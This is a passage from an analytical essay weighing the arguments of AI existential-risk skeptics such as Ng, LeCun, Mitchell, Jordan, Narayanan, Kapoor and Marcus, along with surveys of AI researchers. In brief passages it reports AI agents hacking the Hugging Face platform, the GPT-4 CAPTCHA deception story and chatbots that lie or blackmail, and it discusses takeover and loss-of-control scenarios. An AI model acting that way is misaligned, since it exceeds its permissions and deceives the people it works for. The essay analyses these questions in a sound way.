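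The result is extremely sensitive to such judgements. If someone thinks the three probabilities are 5%, 30% and 30%, the product is 0.45%, or about one in 220. If you are 90% confident in Ng's numbers and give these more pessimistic ones a 10% chance, your overall estimate should be about 0.045%, or one in 2,200, which is 4,500 times Ng's figure. You would have to be almost certain that Ng's inputs are right to get an estimate near one in 10 million, and Ng himself did not claim to be.

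The calculation is also incomplete, because it covers only one route to extinction, in which one leading system acts against all the others. Ng discusses AI-assisted bioweapons separately and argues that the laboratory work would remain very difficult, but he gives no probability for them. He does not consider several AI systems acting together, or a permanent loss of human control that leaves people alive, which would also be an existential catastrophe. Even if one in 10 million were right for his scenario, it would not be the total existential risk from AI.

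### Ng's demand for a concrete path

I suspect few people take the figure of one in 10 million literally, and Ng's broader complaint does not depend on it. He told the senators that he had spoken to many of the leading people who worry about extinction and still did not see "any plausible path" to it. Most of their arguments, he wrote, come down to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove, just as nobody can prove that radio signals from Earth will not attract murderous aliens.

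He also has an explanation for why so many people, including AI scientists, overestimate the danger. He cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people asked about the chance of a tsunami picture one and then overestimate the probability. People are generally bad at estimating tiny probabilities. If the real chance of a catastrophe were 0.0001%, most would give a higher number.

Ng is surely right that "it could happen" is not a sufficient argument, and neither is a vivid image. But the tsunami explanation works only if the true probability of extinction is tiny, which is the point in dispute. People also underestimate disasters they have never experienced.

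In 2019, when LeCun made a similar demand for a path, Russell gave the standard reply. He argued that if researchers keep making systems better at achieving fixed objectives, one can see that the result would be a problem without knowing how a future system will achieve them. Similarly, a novice who plays a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. This is a fair reply to someone who wants a detailed story, but anyone who gives it still needs to show that AI would be competing against people at all, which is what Ng doubts.

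Ng's calculation gives the two sides something definite to argue about, because a concerned expert can say which of the three probabilities is too low and why. Ng wanted more funding for government bodies such as the Department of Energy to do this analysis properly, by listing the steps that would lead to each catastrophe and estimating the odds. He also called for a law to make large AI companies more transparent. In practice, he is less dismissive than the phrase "science fiction" suggests. A concerned expert could support most of these proposals, though probably not his opposition to regulating the technology itself.

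Ng wrote in the statement that assessing AI risks requires something better than "simply appealing to authority and taking the average of people's opinions", which bears directly on the argument from independent agreement. If he is right, Hinton's alarm and Ng's own calm should both count for little until someone has examined the reasons behind them.

### Where LeCun and Ng agree

Some of the claims LeCun and Ng share don't bear on how likely extinction is, because they could be true even if the danger were real. Both accuse AI companies of hyping the danger out of self-interest. Both also say the warnings do harm, with Ng mentioning students who avoid the field and LeCun mentioning depressed teenagers.

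LeCun and Ng share two premises. One is that AI is a general-purpose technology like earlier ones. Ng compares large AI models to powerful electric motors, which can go into a car or into a dangerous medical device, and concludes that governments should regulate how the models are used rather than the models themselves. LeCun told Axios that there is "nothing qualitatively different" about this technological revolution, and that AI is another set of tools. He told Manyika that even if AI systems become better at research than the scientists who direct them, "we will still be their boss", just as a professor still supervises a brilliant PhD student.

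The comparison to a motor suits a system that classifies X-rays but suits an AI agent much less well, because a motor does not choose the means to an end, and LeCun's architecture is designed to do so. As for the PhD student, LeCun himself notes that the relationship is meant to make the student autonomous.

Both also assume that good AI will stop bad AI. LeCun claims that a specialised machine would beat a rogue one every time, and the second step in Ng's calculation puts the chance that other leading systems fail to stop a rogue at less than 1%. Neither gives much evidence for this. LeCun's claim assumes that the defender has similar computing resources, but Ng points out, when discussing cybersecurity, that a hostile state with advanced AI might find weaknesses that a regional bank cannot. The defending systems must also be trustworthy. If they come from similar training and share a flaw,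 they may fail together.

However, LeCun thinks LLMs are safe largely because they understand too little, while Ng thinks they are safe partly because they already understand what people want. If LLMs turn out to be more capable than LeCun believed, that is a reason to doubt him, but not necessarily Ng. Their opinions are therefore at least partly independent evidence. A mistake about AI defenders, though, would weaken both arguments. Without AI defenders, Ng's own figures give a risk of one in 100,000 instead of one in 10 million, and LeCun loses the safeguard he kept in case all the others failed.

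## What do Melanie Mitchell and other academic skeptics dispute?

LeCun and Ng argue mainly that people will keep advanced AI under control. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts the more basic premise that today's AI is turning into the kind of mind that would need controlling. The machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus share parts of her objection, but they differ a good deal over how much risk remains.

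### Mitchell's argument

Mitchell gave her current view in an essay of June 2026, The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, and in a podcast interview that July, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Neither is mainly about extinction, but together with her statements in 2023 they suggest this argument:

1. The fear of superintelligence treats intelligence as one quantity, which engineers can separate from the rest of a mind and then raise without limit.
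2. Human intelligence depends on having a body, drives such as curiosity, a culture to learn from, and care about what happens.
3. LLMs lack these things, and their abilities are too uneven for any single quantity to describe.
4. High benchmark scores do not show that AI has general intelligence.
5. AI looks like an agent with its own aims mainly because it talks like a person.

Conclusion: there is no good evidence that AI is becoming a superhuman agent that could destroy humanity.

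Babies learn by poking at things and watching how people react, while an LLM learns by predicting text. Mitchell told Griffiths (2023), who interviewed her before a public debate, that much of what people know about the world and one another never gets written down, so a system that learns only from text will miss it.

If she is right, "a thousand times more intelligent than a person" may not mean anything definite. Athletic ability, similarly, covers sprinting, lifting, balance and much else, and no single factor improves them all together.

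But the case for concern does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. An AI could be dangerous if it were far better than people at hacking, persuasion, planning and designing other AIs, even if it were bad at everything else. It would not need humanlike drives either. In Russell's example, a coffee-fetching robot disables a human even though its only goal is its reward. Mitchell writes that LLMs lack people's "profound caring about the consequences of our actions". That lack is not reassuring, because concerned experts fear a capable system that does not care about the consequences.

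Her argument works better against the idea that an AI could think its way to superintelligence overnight. If learning about the world requires acting in it, even a very clever system would have to run experiments and wait for the results. That would give people more time, though it is hard to say how much.

### Clever Hans and the benchmarks

Much of the evidence that AI is matching or surpassing human ability comes from benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. Mitchell likes to compare them to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Many scientists believed that Hans could count. Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when it could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been reading unconscious signals in people's faces.

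She described a modern equivalent to Quanta Magazine. An AI system seemed good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers, but it could still answer them when researchers withheld the diagrams, apparently by relying on the wording of the questions.

The Yale Review essay has more examples. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had already seen the earlier problems. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that adding an irrelevant detail to simple word problems made every model they tested do substantially worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. A model that subtracts the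 five is following the usual pattern of such problems without understanding this one.

Psychologists would call that performance without competence, as when a student memorises a solution but cannot solve a slightly different problem. Mitchell also objects to treating jobs as collections of tasks. She points out that AI beats doctors on benchmarks for reading scans, yet there is a shortage of radiologists.

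These are good reasons to distrust a high score, but they are much weaker when an AI solves a problem nobody had solved before. By the time of the interview, an AI had solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem by joining two areas of mathematics in an unexpected way, and its training data could not have contained the answer. Mitchell agreed that this was creative. But she wondered how many wrong paths the system had tried, and compared it to EURISKO, an old program that generated hundreds of mathematical ideas, most of them junk, and left a human to find the interesting ones. She also recalled that Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 did not necessarily lead to anything in other fields.

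Deep Blue seems a poor comparison because it could only play chess, while LLMs can also write software and hold conversations. The number of wrong paths a system tries matters for understanding how it works but matters less for safety, because a hacking program that fails 999 times can still break in on the next attempt.

Mitchell is also less sure about the future than her reputation as a skeptic suggests. She told Quanta Magazine that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human-made data could get AI this far. Her son, who is doing a PhD in machine learning, worries that AI will soon do all the research in the field and improve itself. Asked whether the field would still attract her if she were starting out today, she said she would be worried at that age, but didn't know whether she would agree with her son. Her uncertainty matters because self-improving AI is central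 to most fears of superintelligence.

### Do uneven abilities make AI safer?

Researchers call the mixture of brilliance and silly mistakes "jagged intelligence". Silly mistakes alone don't show that a system will not take over the world. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reach a mixed conclusion about how jaggedness affects the risk.

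They first propose a way to measure it. For each task, they compare the model with people:

z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

A z of 2 means the model scored two standard deviations better than the average person in the comparison group. They cap extreme values so that one very large result does not dominate the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across all the tasks. A model with the same z-score on every task has an index of 0.

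Their worked example compares two generations of Google's Gemini:

| Model | z, mathematics contest | z, visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and much less jagged. Two tasks prove little, and Morris and colleagues offer them only as an illustration. The mathematics contest has 15 questions, so a perfect score would give a z of only about 2.5. The older model was already close to that ceiling, so almost any big improvement in visual puzzles would have lowered the index. Still, the example shows why today's gaps may not last.

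A jagged system may lack the broad competence to carry out a long plan by itself. If it needs people to fill the gaps, they have a chance to notice what it is doing, which arguably lowers the risk of losing control. But a system with superhuman coding skills and poor awareness of context could cause a serious accident by pursuing a narrow objective without anticipating the side effects. Misuse may also become more likely, presumably because a malicious person can supply whatever the system lacks.

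Jaggedness also makes danger harder to foresee. If abilities rose evenly, researchers could test a few and infer the rest. But they can track a jagged system's general level quite accurately and still be surprised by a sudden jump in one dangerous skill. Morris and colleagues therefore want to track both the jumps and the general level, because a rising level makes dangerous jumps more likely.

Uneven abilities therefore probably make an AI takeover less likely for now, but they also make it harder to predict when that will change. This weakens both confident predictions of doom by a particular year and Mitchell's reassurance. If, as she argues, an AI's success at one task predicts little about its performance on another, then its failure at arithmetic is not much evidence about its ability to hack.

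### Is AI an agent or a library?

Mitchell blames some of the fear of AI on the name "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy wanted that name when the field took shape in the 1950s, while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing", which would probably have stirred less emotion.

In The Yale Review, Mitchell discusses an alternative view of LLMs as a cultural and social technology, comparable to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. These technologies let people use what others have learned and coordinate on a large scale. The choice of metaphor affects policy. Governments that see AI as a new kind of tool might regulate its uses, as they do with medical devices and cars, while those that see it as an agent that may go rogue might limit the computing power companies can use for training.

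Mitchell has a good example of how the agent metaphor misleads. In 2023 The New York Times reported that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker. Mitchell looked into the story and told Griffiths that GPT-4 could not hire anyone or even access the web. A human had suggested using a site for hiring casual workers and had typed everything in.

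That correction does not apply to the systems of 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which a library could not do. Such a system doesn't need a self or feelings to be an agent, because "agent" in the technical sense means only something that selects actions to reach a goal, and companies are deliberately building software that does this.

The list of social technologies is also less reassuring than it seems, because markets and bureaucracies are often very hard to control, and some have done terrible harm, even though they have no desires. In an exchange with LeCun, Russell made a similar point about fossil-fuel companies.

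### The dangers that Mitchell takes seriously

Mitchell still thinks AI can do harm, and the subtitle of her essay refers to "dangerous unknowns". She worries that people are rushing AI into every part of life when it is inconsistent, easy to manipulate and bad at estimating when it might be wrong. She gives the example of a 2018 neural network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. But it was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in the training photographs of malignant lesions. A doctor who trusted its benchmark score might have missed a cancer.

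According to her newsletter's archive, Mitchell also wrote a column for *Science* in July 2025 about why chatbots lie, gaslight and blackmail. In 2023 she told Griffiths that AI could magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps disrupt economies.

She thinks these dangers stop short of an existential catastrophe mainly because complex societies are resilient. Their many layers of institutions and technology protect them against sudden shocks. She called malicious use the only plausible route to catastrophe, and doubted that even this would get past all these protections.

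Resilience matters, and forecasts of catastrophe often neglect it. But societies have mostly shown it against shocks that did not adapt, such as earthquakes. A capable AI, or a person using one, could look for the weakest layer and try again after each failure. The unreliability that worries Mitchell might also weaken resilience, since the banks, hospitals and power companies that make up those layers may come to depend on AI.

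### The Munk debate of June 2023

The interviews with Griffiths preceded a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, in which Mitchell and LeCun faced Bengio and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat".

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. Afterwards, 64% agreed and 36% disagreed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a three-point swing and a win for the skeptics.

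LeCun and Mitchell won very narrowly. Von Wendt (2023), who supported Bengio and Tegmark, explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for votes by email. Nobody outside knows how many people answered. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the totals would be the same if 10% had moved towards the skeptics and 7% had moved the other way. The vote is therefore weak evidence that the skeptics were more persuasive, and it is no evidence about which side was right.

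The arguments are more informative. Tegmark told Griffiths that AI could wipe people out in three ways:

- An AI could pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing forests for money.
- Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible could tell an obedient AI to do it.
- Companies, armies and governments that hand decisions to AI could outcompete those that do not, until people are neither in control nor needed.

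Bengio stressed that once powerful AI is widely available, somebody will give it malicious or badly mistaken instructions. He also gave a version of the argument from instrumental convergence. He did not know when superhuman AI would arrive, but said he would be worried even if it were 20 years away, because societies are slow to prepare.

LeCun repeated his comparison with jet engines and said that good people would have more powerful AI than bad people. Mitchell argued that AI has no desires or agency and that talk of extinction distracts from its present harms. She also thought that a superintelligent AI would understand what people really meant by their instructions. But, as with Ng's similar argument, an AI could understand what people meant without being motivated to do it.

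The two skeptics disagreed with each other more than their opponents did. In von Wendt's summary, LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future, and Mitchell did not. LeCun put the risk on a par with an asteroid strike, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, while Mitchell considered it negligible and Tegmark put it above 10%. (The summary at first gave Bengio's estimate as 10 to 50%. Bengio corrected this in a comment: the figure was for superhuman AI, not catastrophe, and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.)

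The motion did not give a date, so the speakers could talk past one another. Mitchell's claims were mostly about existing systems and the near future. She told Griffiths that she could not possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years. If a dangerous AI arrives in 2060, everything she said about GPT-4 could be correct and the motion could still be true.

Her argument about distraction has a similar gap. Whether extinction deserves attention depends on how likely it is. Almost any present harm matters more than a one in 100 million chance of extinction, but present harms are a poor reason to ignore a 10% chance. The argument therefore cannot show that the risk is small, because that is one of its premises.

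### Michael I. Jordan on science fiction

Jordan is a professor emeritus at Berkeley who now works at Inria, a French research institute. *Science* has called him "the most influential computer scientist". He told the newspaper *Libération* that he does not consider the concept of superintelligence absurd, but that the term comes from science fiction. He is happy for people to discuss it on the side, but thinks it harms the development of technology and the outlook of young people when it dominates the conversation. He prefers to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) has the full interview.

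He summarises Hinton's argument like this:

1. Researchers have worked out how the brain learns.
2. They can reproduce it in silicon.
3. They can then make as many copies as they like.
4. The copies can pool what they learn, which leads to exponential growth and superintelligence.

Jordan goes too far when he says that none of these steps is credible. Copying is routine, because an AI model is a file, and companies run huge numbers of copies at once. Pooling is also an ordinary part of training, in which many copies process different data and the system combines the resulting changes. The claim about the brain is much more doubtful, but Hinton's conclusion doesn't really depend on it. Current AI is useful even though, as Mitchell notes, neural networks have moved a long way from their inspiration in neuroscience. Jordan would have a better argument if he concentrated on the weakest step,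 the last one, from shared learning to runaway growth.

He is also scathing about the young people who sound the alarm at AI companies. He says many are naive 25-year-olds from the humanities who have never built real products, and who resign to feel virtuous after they have secured their stock options. That description hardly fits Coxon, who worked on pretraining and left before his Anthropic shares vested, or the senior colleagues who backed him.

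Jordan makes his most useful point about the hacking of Hugging Face, which he calls bad engineering. He says chemical engineers would never let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go wrong, but OpenAI let its agents do anything and encouraged them. He thinks the companies behave like this partly because they imagine the Chinese must be doing the same.

Even if Jordan is right, poor engineering explains why the agents had the opportunity but doesn't explain why they took it. It would also be worrying if some leading AI companies were running reckless experiments because they feared their competitors. Coxon made much the same complaint, so although Jordan and Coxon disagree about what the technology could become, they have surprisingly similar views of the people building it.

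### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, offers the most developed alternative to the idea of superintelligence. The paper calls AI "normal" because it views AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argues that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. The term does not imply that AI is unimportant, since the paper also considers electricity and the internet normal.

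Their case rests on how slowly technologies spread. They distinguish invention, such as a new kind of AI model, from innovation, which turns it into products. People and companies must then decide to adopt those products, and the technology has to diffuse through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital, for example, needs time to reorganise around a better model. They therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society, even if its abilities improve quickly.

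They also expect people and organisations to stay in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. They think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. They recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, so that society can absorb accidents and misuse. They warn that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse, with inequality among the likely harms.

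A normal technology can still cause a lot of trouble. The journalist Derek Thompson writes that their view allows for financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, and a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining.

There is good historical evidence that technology spreads slowly through the economy, but this may not protect anyone from a system inside an AI company. Before hospitals or law firms adopt its newest model, the company can already use it to write code and design the next one. The AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" scenario, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will start to improve itself within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting systems will prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong about what AI cannot do.

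Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to estimate probabilities. Claims about existential risk are usually about less likely outcomes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI stays normal, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it doesn't. Their median forecast would be correct, but the risk of catastrophe would be 5%. An expert who believed this could agree with almost everything in their essay and still be concerned about existential risk.

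Resilience has a similar limit. It is an excellent policy against disasters that leave most of society working, which includes most accidents and cyberattacks. By definition, people do not recover from an existential catastrophe. Resilience could still stop a smaller disaster from growing into one, so it is useful to both sides, but it is not enough on its own if the larger danger is real.

### Common ground with "AI 2027"

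In July 2025, Kapoor and one of the people behind "AI 2027" attended a two-day workshop with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini and others. The participants tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and failed. Carlini then helped the two camps write a joint statement, which appeared that November (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*). Yet *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor explain their thesis, has a section on why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

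Much of the agreement concerns "strong AGI", which they define roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the result will not be normal at all if somebody develops and deploys it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

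The two camps also agree on several points that bear directly on existential risk:

- Nobody has solved alignment, and AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss.
- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.
- AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decisions.
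- Developers should be open about their safety measures, independent auditors should test the systems, and whistleblowers need better protection.
- A rapid, secret improvement in AI's abilities would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

LeCun and Ng would probably not agree with all of that. It is also more than many people would expect from two academics whom others cite as skeptics.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about strong AGI. The three "AI 2027" forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory just by making models larger, because it needs feedback from the real world, which takes time. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The forecasters think alignment will be essential for strong AGI because other methods of control will fail, whereas Narayanan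 and Kapoor put more trust in those methods.

In an earlier post that Asterisk quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Benchmark scores will not settle the dispute, because both camps already expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Both also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, that forecast failed within a year. The failure suggests that even the more worried camp underestimated AI's abilities, but it does not show which camp is right, because both made the same forecast.

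### Gary Marcus and the deadline of 2030

Marcus has criticised LLMs for years, but he also worries about AI. Two days after Coxon resigned, Marcus told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that they need not fear extinction by 2030. In the same piece he defended Coxon against false attacks, accepted that people at the AI companies sincerely believe in the danger, and found it terrifying that they carry on regardless.

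Marcus grants more than most skeptics do. He thinks superintelligence will presumably come eventually, though he does not think machines are trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". But he argues that even if an AI were superintelligent and hostile, somebody would still have to explain how it would kill every last human, and he has never seen a sophisticated answer. He complains that people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work. The best attempt he has read is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He praises it as a call to take AI risk seriously but finds its account of the extinction itself weak.

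This is a good objection to a confident prediction of total extinction within about four years, because people live in many places, some of them very hard to reach. But Marcus's question about the last human does not apply if an AI takes permanent control and leaves a billion people alive, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

Marcus also argues that a decade of alarm has backfired. He says each warning that AI could kill everyone attracts more investment, which has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, and that this concentration of power is itself dangerous. He adds that the safety work funded by people who fear extinction has not solved the core problem. Both claims may be true, but the second is a reason for more concern if superintelligence is coming eventually and nobody knows how to control it. Marcus could reject Coxon's warning about 2030 and still agree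 with Bengio about 2050.

### Who holds which position?

Most of the academics either combine the belief that the risk is negligible with another of the four kinds of skepticism or do not hold that belief at all. Mitchell is the hardest to place because she was more dismissive in 2023 than in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor fit best among those who think nobody can estimate the risk, because they offer no probability and think strong AGI is beyond what anyone can reasonably foresee.

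| Skeptic | Kind of skepticism | What they grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yann LeCun | Negligible | Machines will eventually match people in every domain |
| Andrew Ng | Negligible | The numbers in his estimate are debatable, and large AI companies should be more transparent |
| Melanie Mitchell | Negligible for the foreseeable future, impossible to estimate beyond it, and the wrong priority | Unreliable AI is dangerous, and malicious use is a plausible route to serious harm |
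| Michael I. Jordan | Negligible, and the wrong priority | AI companies have run reckless experiments |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Impossible to estimate, and the wrong basis for policy | Alignment is unsolved, and strong AGI within a decade would not be normal |
| Gary Marcus | Remote, and the wrong priority | Superintelligence will presumably come eventually |
| Brookings commentary | Remote | Building superintelligence would be extremely risky without progress on alignment |
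| Emily Bender | Wrong priority | AI already causes serious harm, including discrimination and surveillance |
| AlgorithmWatch | Wrong priority | Long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously |

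## How common is skepticism among AI researchers?

Journalists and debate organisers look for eminent experts who are willing to argue in public. The arguments of LeCun, Ng and Mitchell therefore illustrate the case against existential risk, but they do not show how many AI researchers accept it. For the same reason, Hinton and Bengio's statements reveal little about how common concern is.

### Why a list of names is not a sample

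Measuring how common an opinion is requires a list of everyone in the group (a sampling frame) and a way of picking people from it that doesn't depend on their opinions. A list of famous names provides neither. In October 2025, The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said it does not (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*). Even if the editors had drawn the five at random from an evenly divided field, they would have got three or more skeptics half the time.

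Surveying more people doesn't make a sample representative if the respondents select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, before hearing a discussion of the subject, put the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similar at 50.5% on average. AI researchers asked a very similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. Small changes in the wording and two years of progress in AI may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event on existential risk are probably more worried than most.

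### What the AI Impacts survey found

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. For the October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses (15%). The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and most participants could claim $50.

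Each respondent saw one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. In the basic version, respondents estimated how likely it is that progress in AI will wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The other two versions included a more specific cause or a deadline.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
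| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median answer to the basic question was 5%, so at least half of those who got it said 5% or more. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, put the chance at 10% or more.

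Nearly everyone also answered a broader question. Respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was again 5%. About 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%.

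So most of these researchers did not dismiss the danger, but about 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues also asked some of them how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". If those people were typical of the whole group, at least one respondent in eight must have blamed misunderstanding to this degree and also given an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more.

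Respondents agreed more about what to do, with 70% wanting society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it has now. This figure overstates support for work on preventing extinction, because the survey defined safety research very broadly, including making models easier to interpret and, in one version of the definition, reducing their biases. Respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. A narrow majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but most did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

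### Where the 3% figure comes from

Skeptics have their own favourite statistic, that only 3% of AI researchers worry most about existential risk. It comes from a University College London (UCL) survey that *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. From 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to a large preprint archive since 2020, the team invited 99,516 at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and offered no payment. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed make up only 4.3% of those invited.

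Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The most common category was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

The 3.4% figure is weaker evidence of skepticism than it looks, because no worry came anywhere near a majority and even the most common one had only about three times that share. The figure also depends on how the team divided the categories. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) each had their own category. Adding these four to the 3.4% gives 12%, slightly more than malicious use. That is an upper limit, since some answers counted in more than one category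 and some of these people were surely not thinking of a catastrophe. But the share of researchers whose main worry is something like losing control of AI could easily be two or three times the well-known 3%.

It would still be a small minority. Among these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks greater. More of them named hype as their main worry (5.1%) than existential risk, but only 1.4% wrote that nothing about AI worried them.

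Karanam, a member of the team, drew a stronger conclusion from the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. That doesn't follow, because researchers can be concerned about existential risk even if other risks worry them more, just as someone who worries most about losing their job may still worry enough about fire to insure the house.

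### How the same people can produce different majorities

A median estimate of 5% and a 3% share for existential risk as the top worry sound like findings from different professions, but one group of people could easily produce both. Imagine 100 researchers with these opinions:

| Number of researchers | Their estimate of the chance of extinction | At least a 10% chance? | Is it their top concern? | Should people study it more? |
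| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 38 | 10% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 28 | 5% | No | No | Yes |
| 30 | 0.1% | No | No | No |
| All 100 | Median 5% | 42 yes, 58 no | 4 yes, 96 no | 70 yes, 30 no |

A journalist could truthfully report that most of them put the chance of extinction below 10%, that 96% are more worried about something else, or that 70% want more research on the danger. The individuals are invented, but I chose totals close to the findings of Grace and colleagues and of O'Donovan and colleagues.

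What people worry about most evidently differs from what they think would be worst, even within a single survey. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven possible harms over the next 30 years, and 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Researchers from the same pool gave extinction a median probability of 5%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who could each pick three top concerns from a list of 24. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a top concern but twentieth for severity, although the comparison is imperfect because experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about.

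Still, the answers from the 38 researchers in the second row are a little strange. Someone who really believed AI had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity would have an excellent reason to worry about that more than about misinformation. Perhaps they think extinction is far off, or that they can't do anything about it. Or they may not really believe the 10% figure, and gave it only because they were asked for a number.

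### How much does the wording matter?

Answers to the three extinction questions give some support to that last explanation. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general. The software assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions. Mentioning a specific cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

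Questions about timing had an even bigger problem. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give them the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain.

Grace and colleagues mention an extreme example from another study, in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events gave much lower numbers. This is better evidence for Ng's claim that people overestimate tiny probabilities than his tsunami example. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, so the effect on them may be smaller, but their 5% is still not a measurement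 of the risk. The graduates' lower answers weren't necessarily right either, since seeing a list of rare events can pull an estimate down too far.

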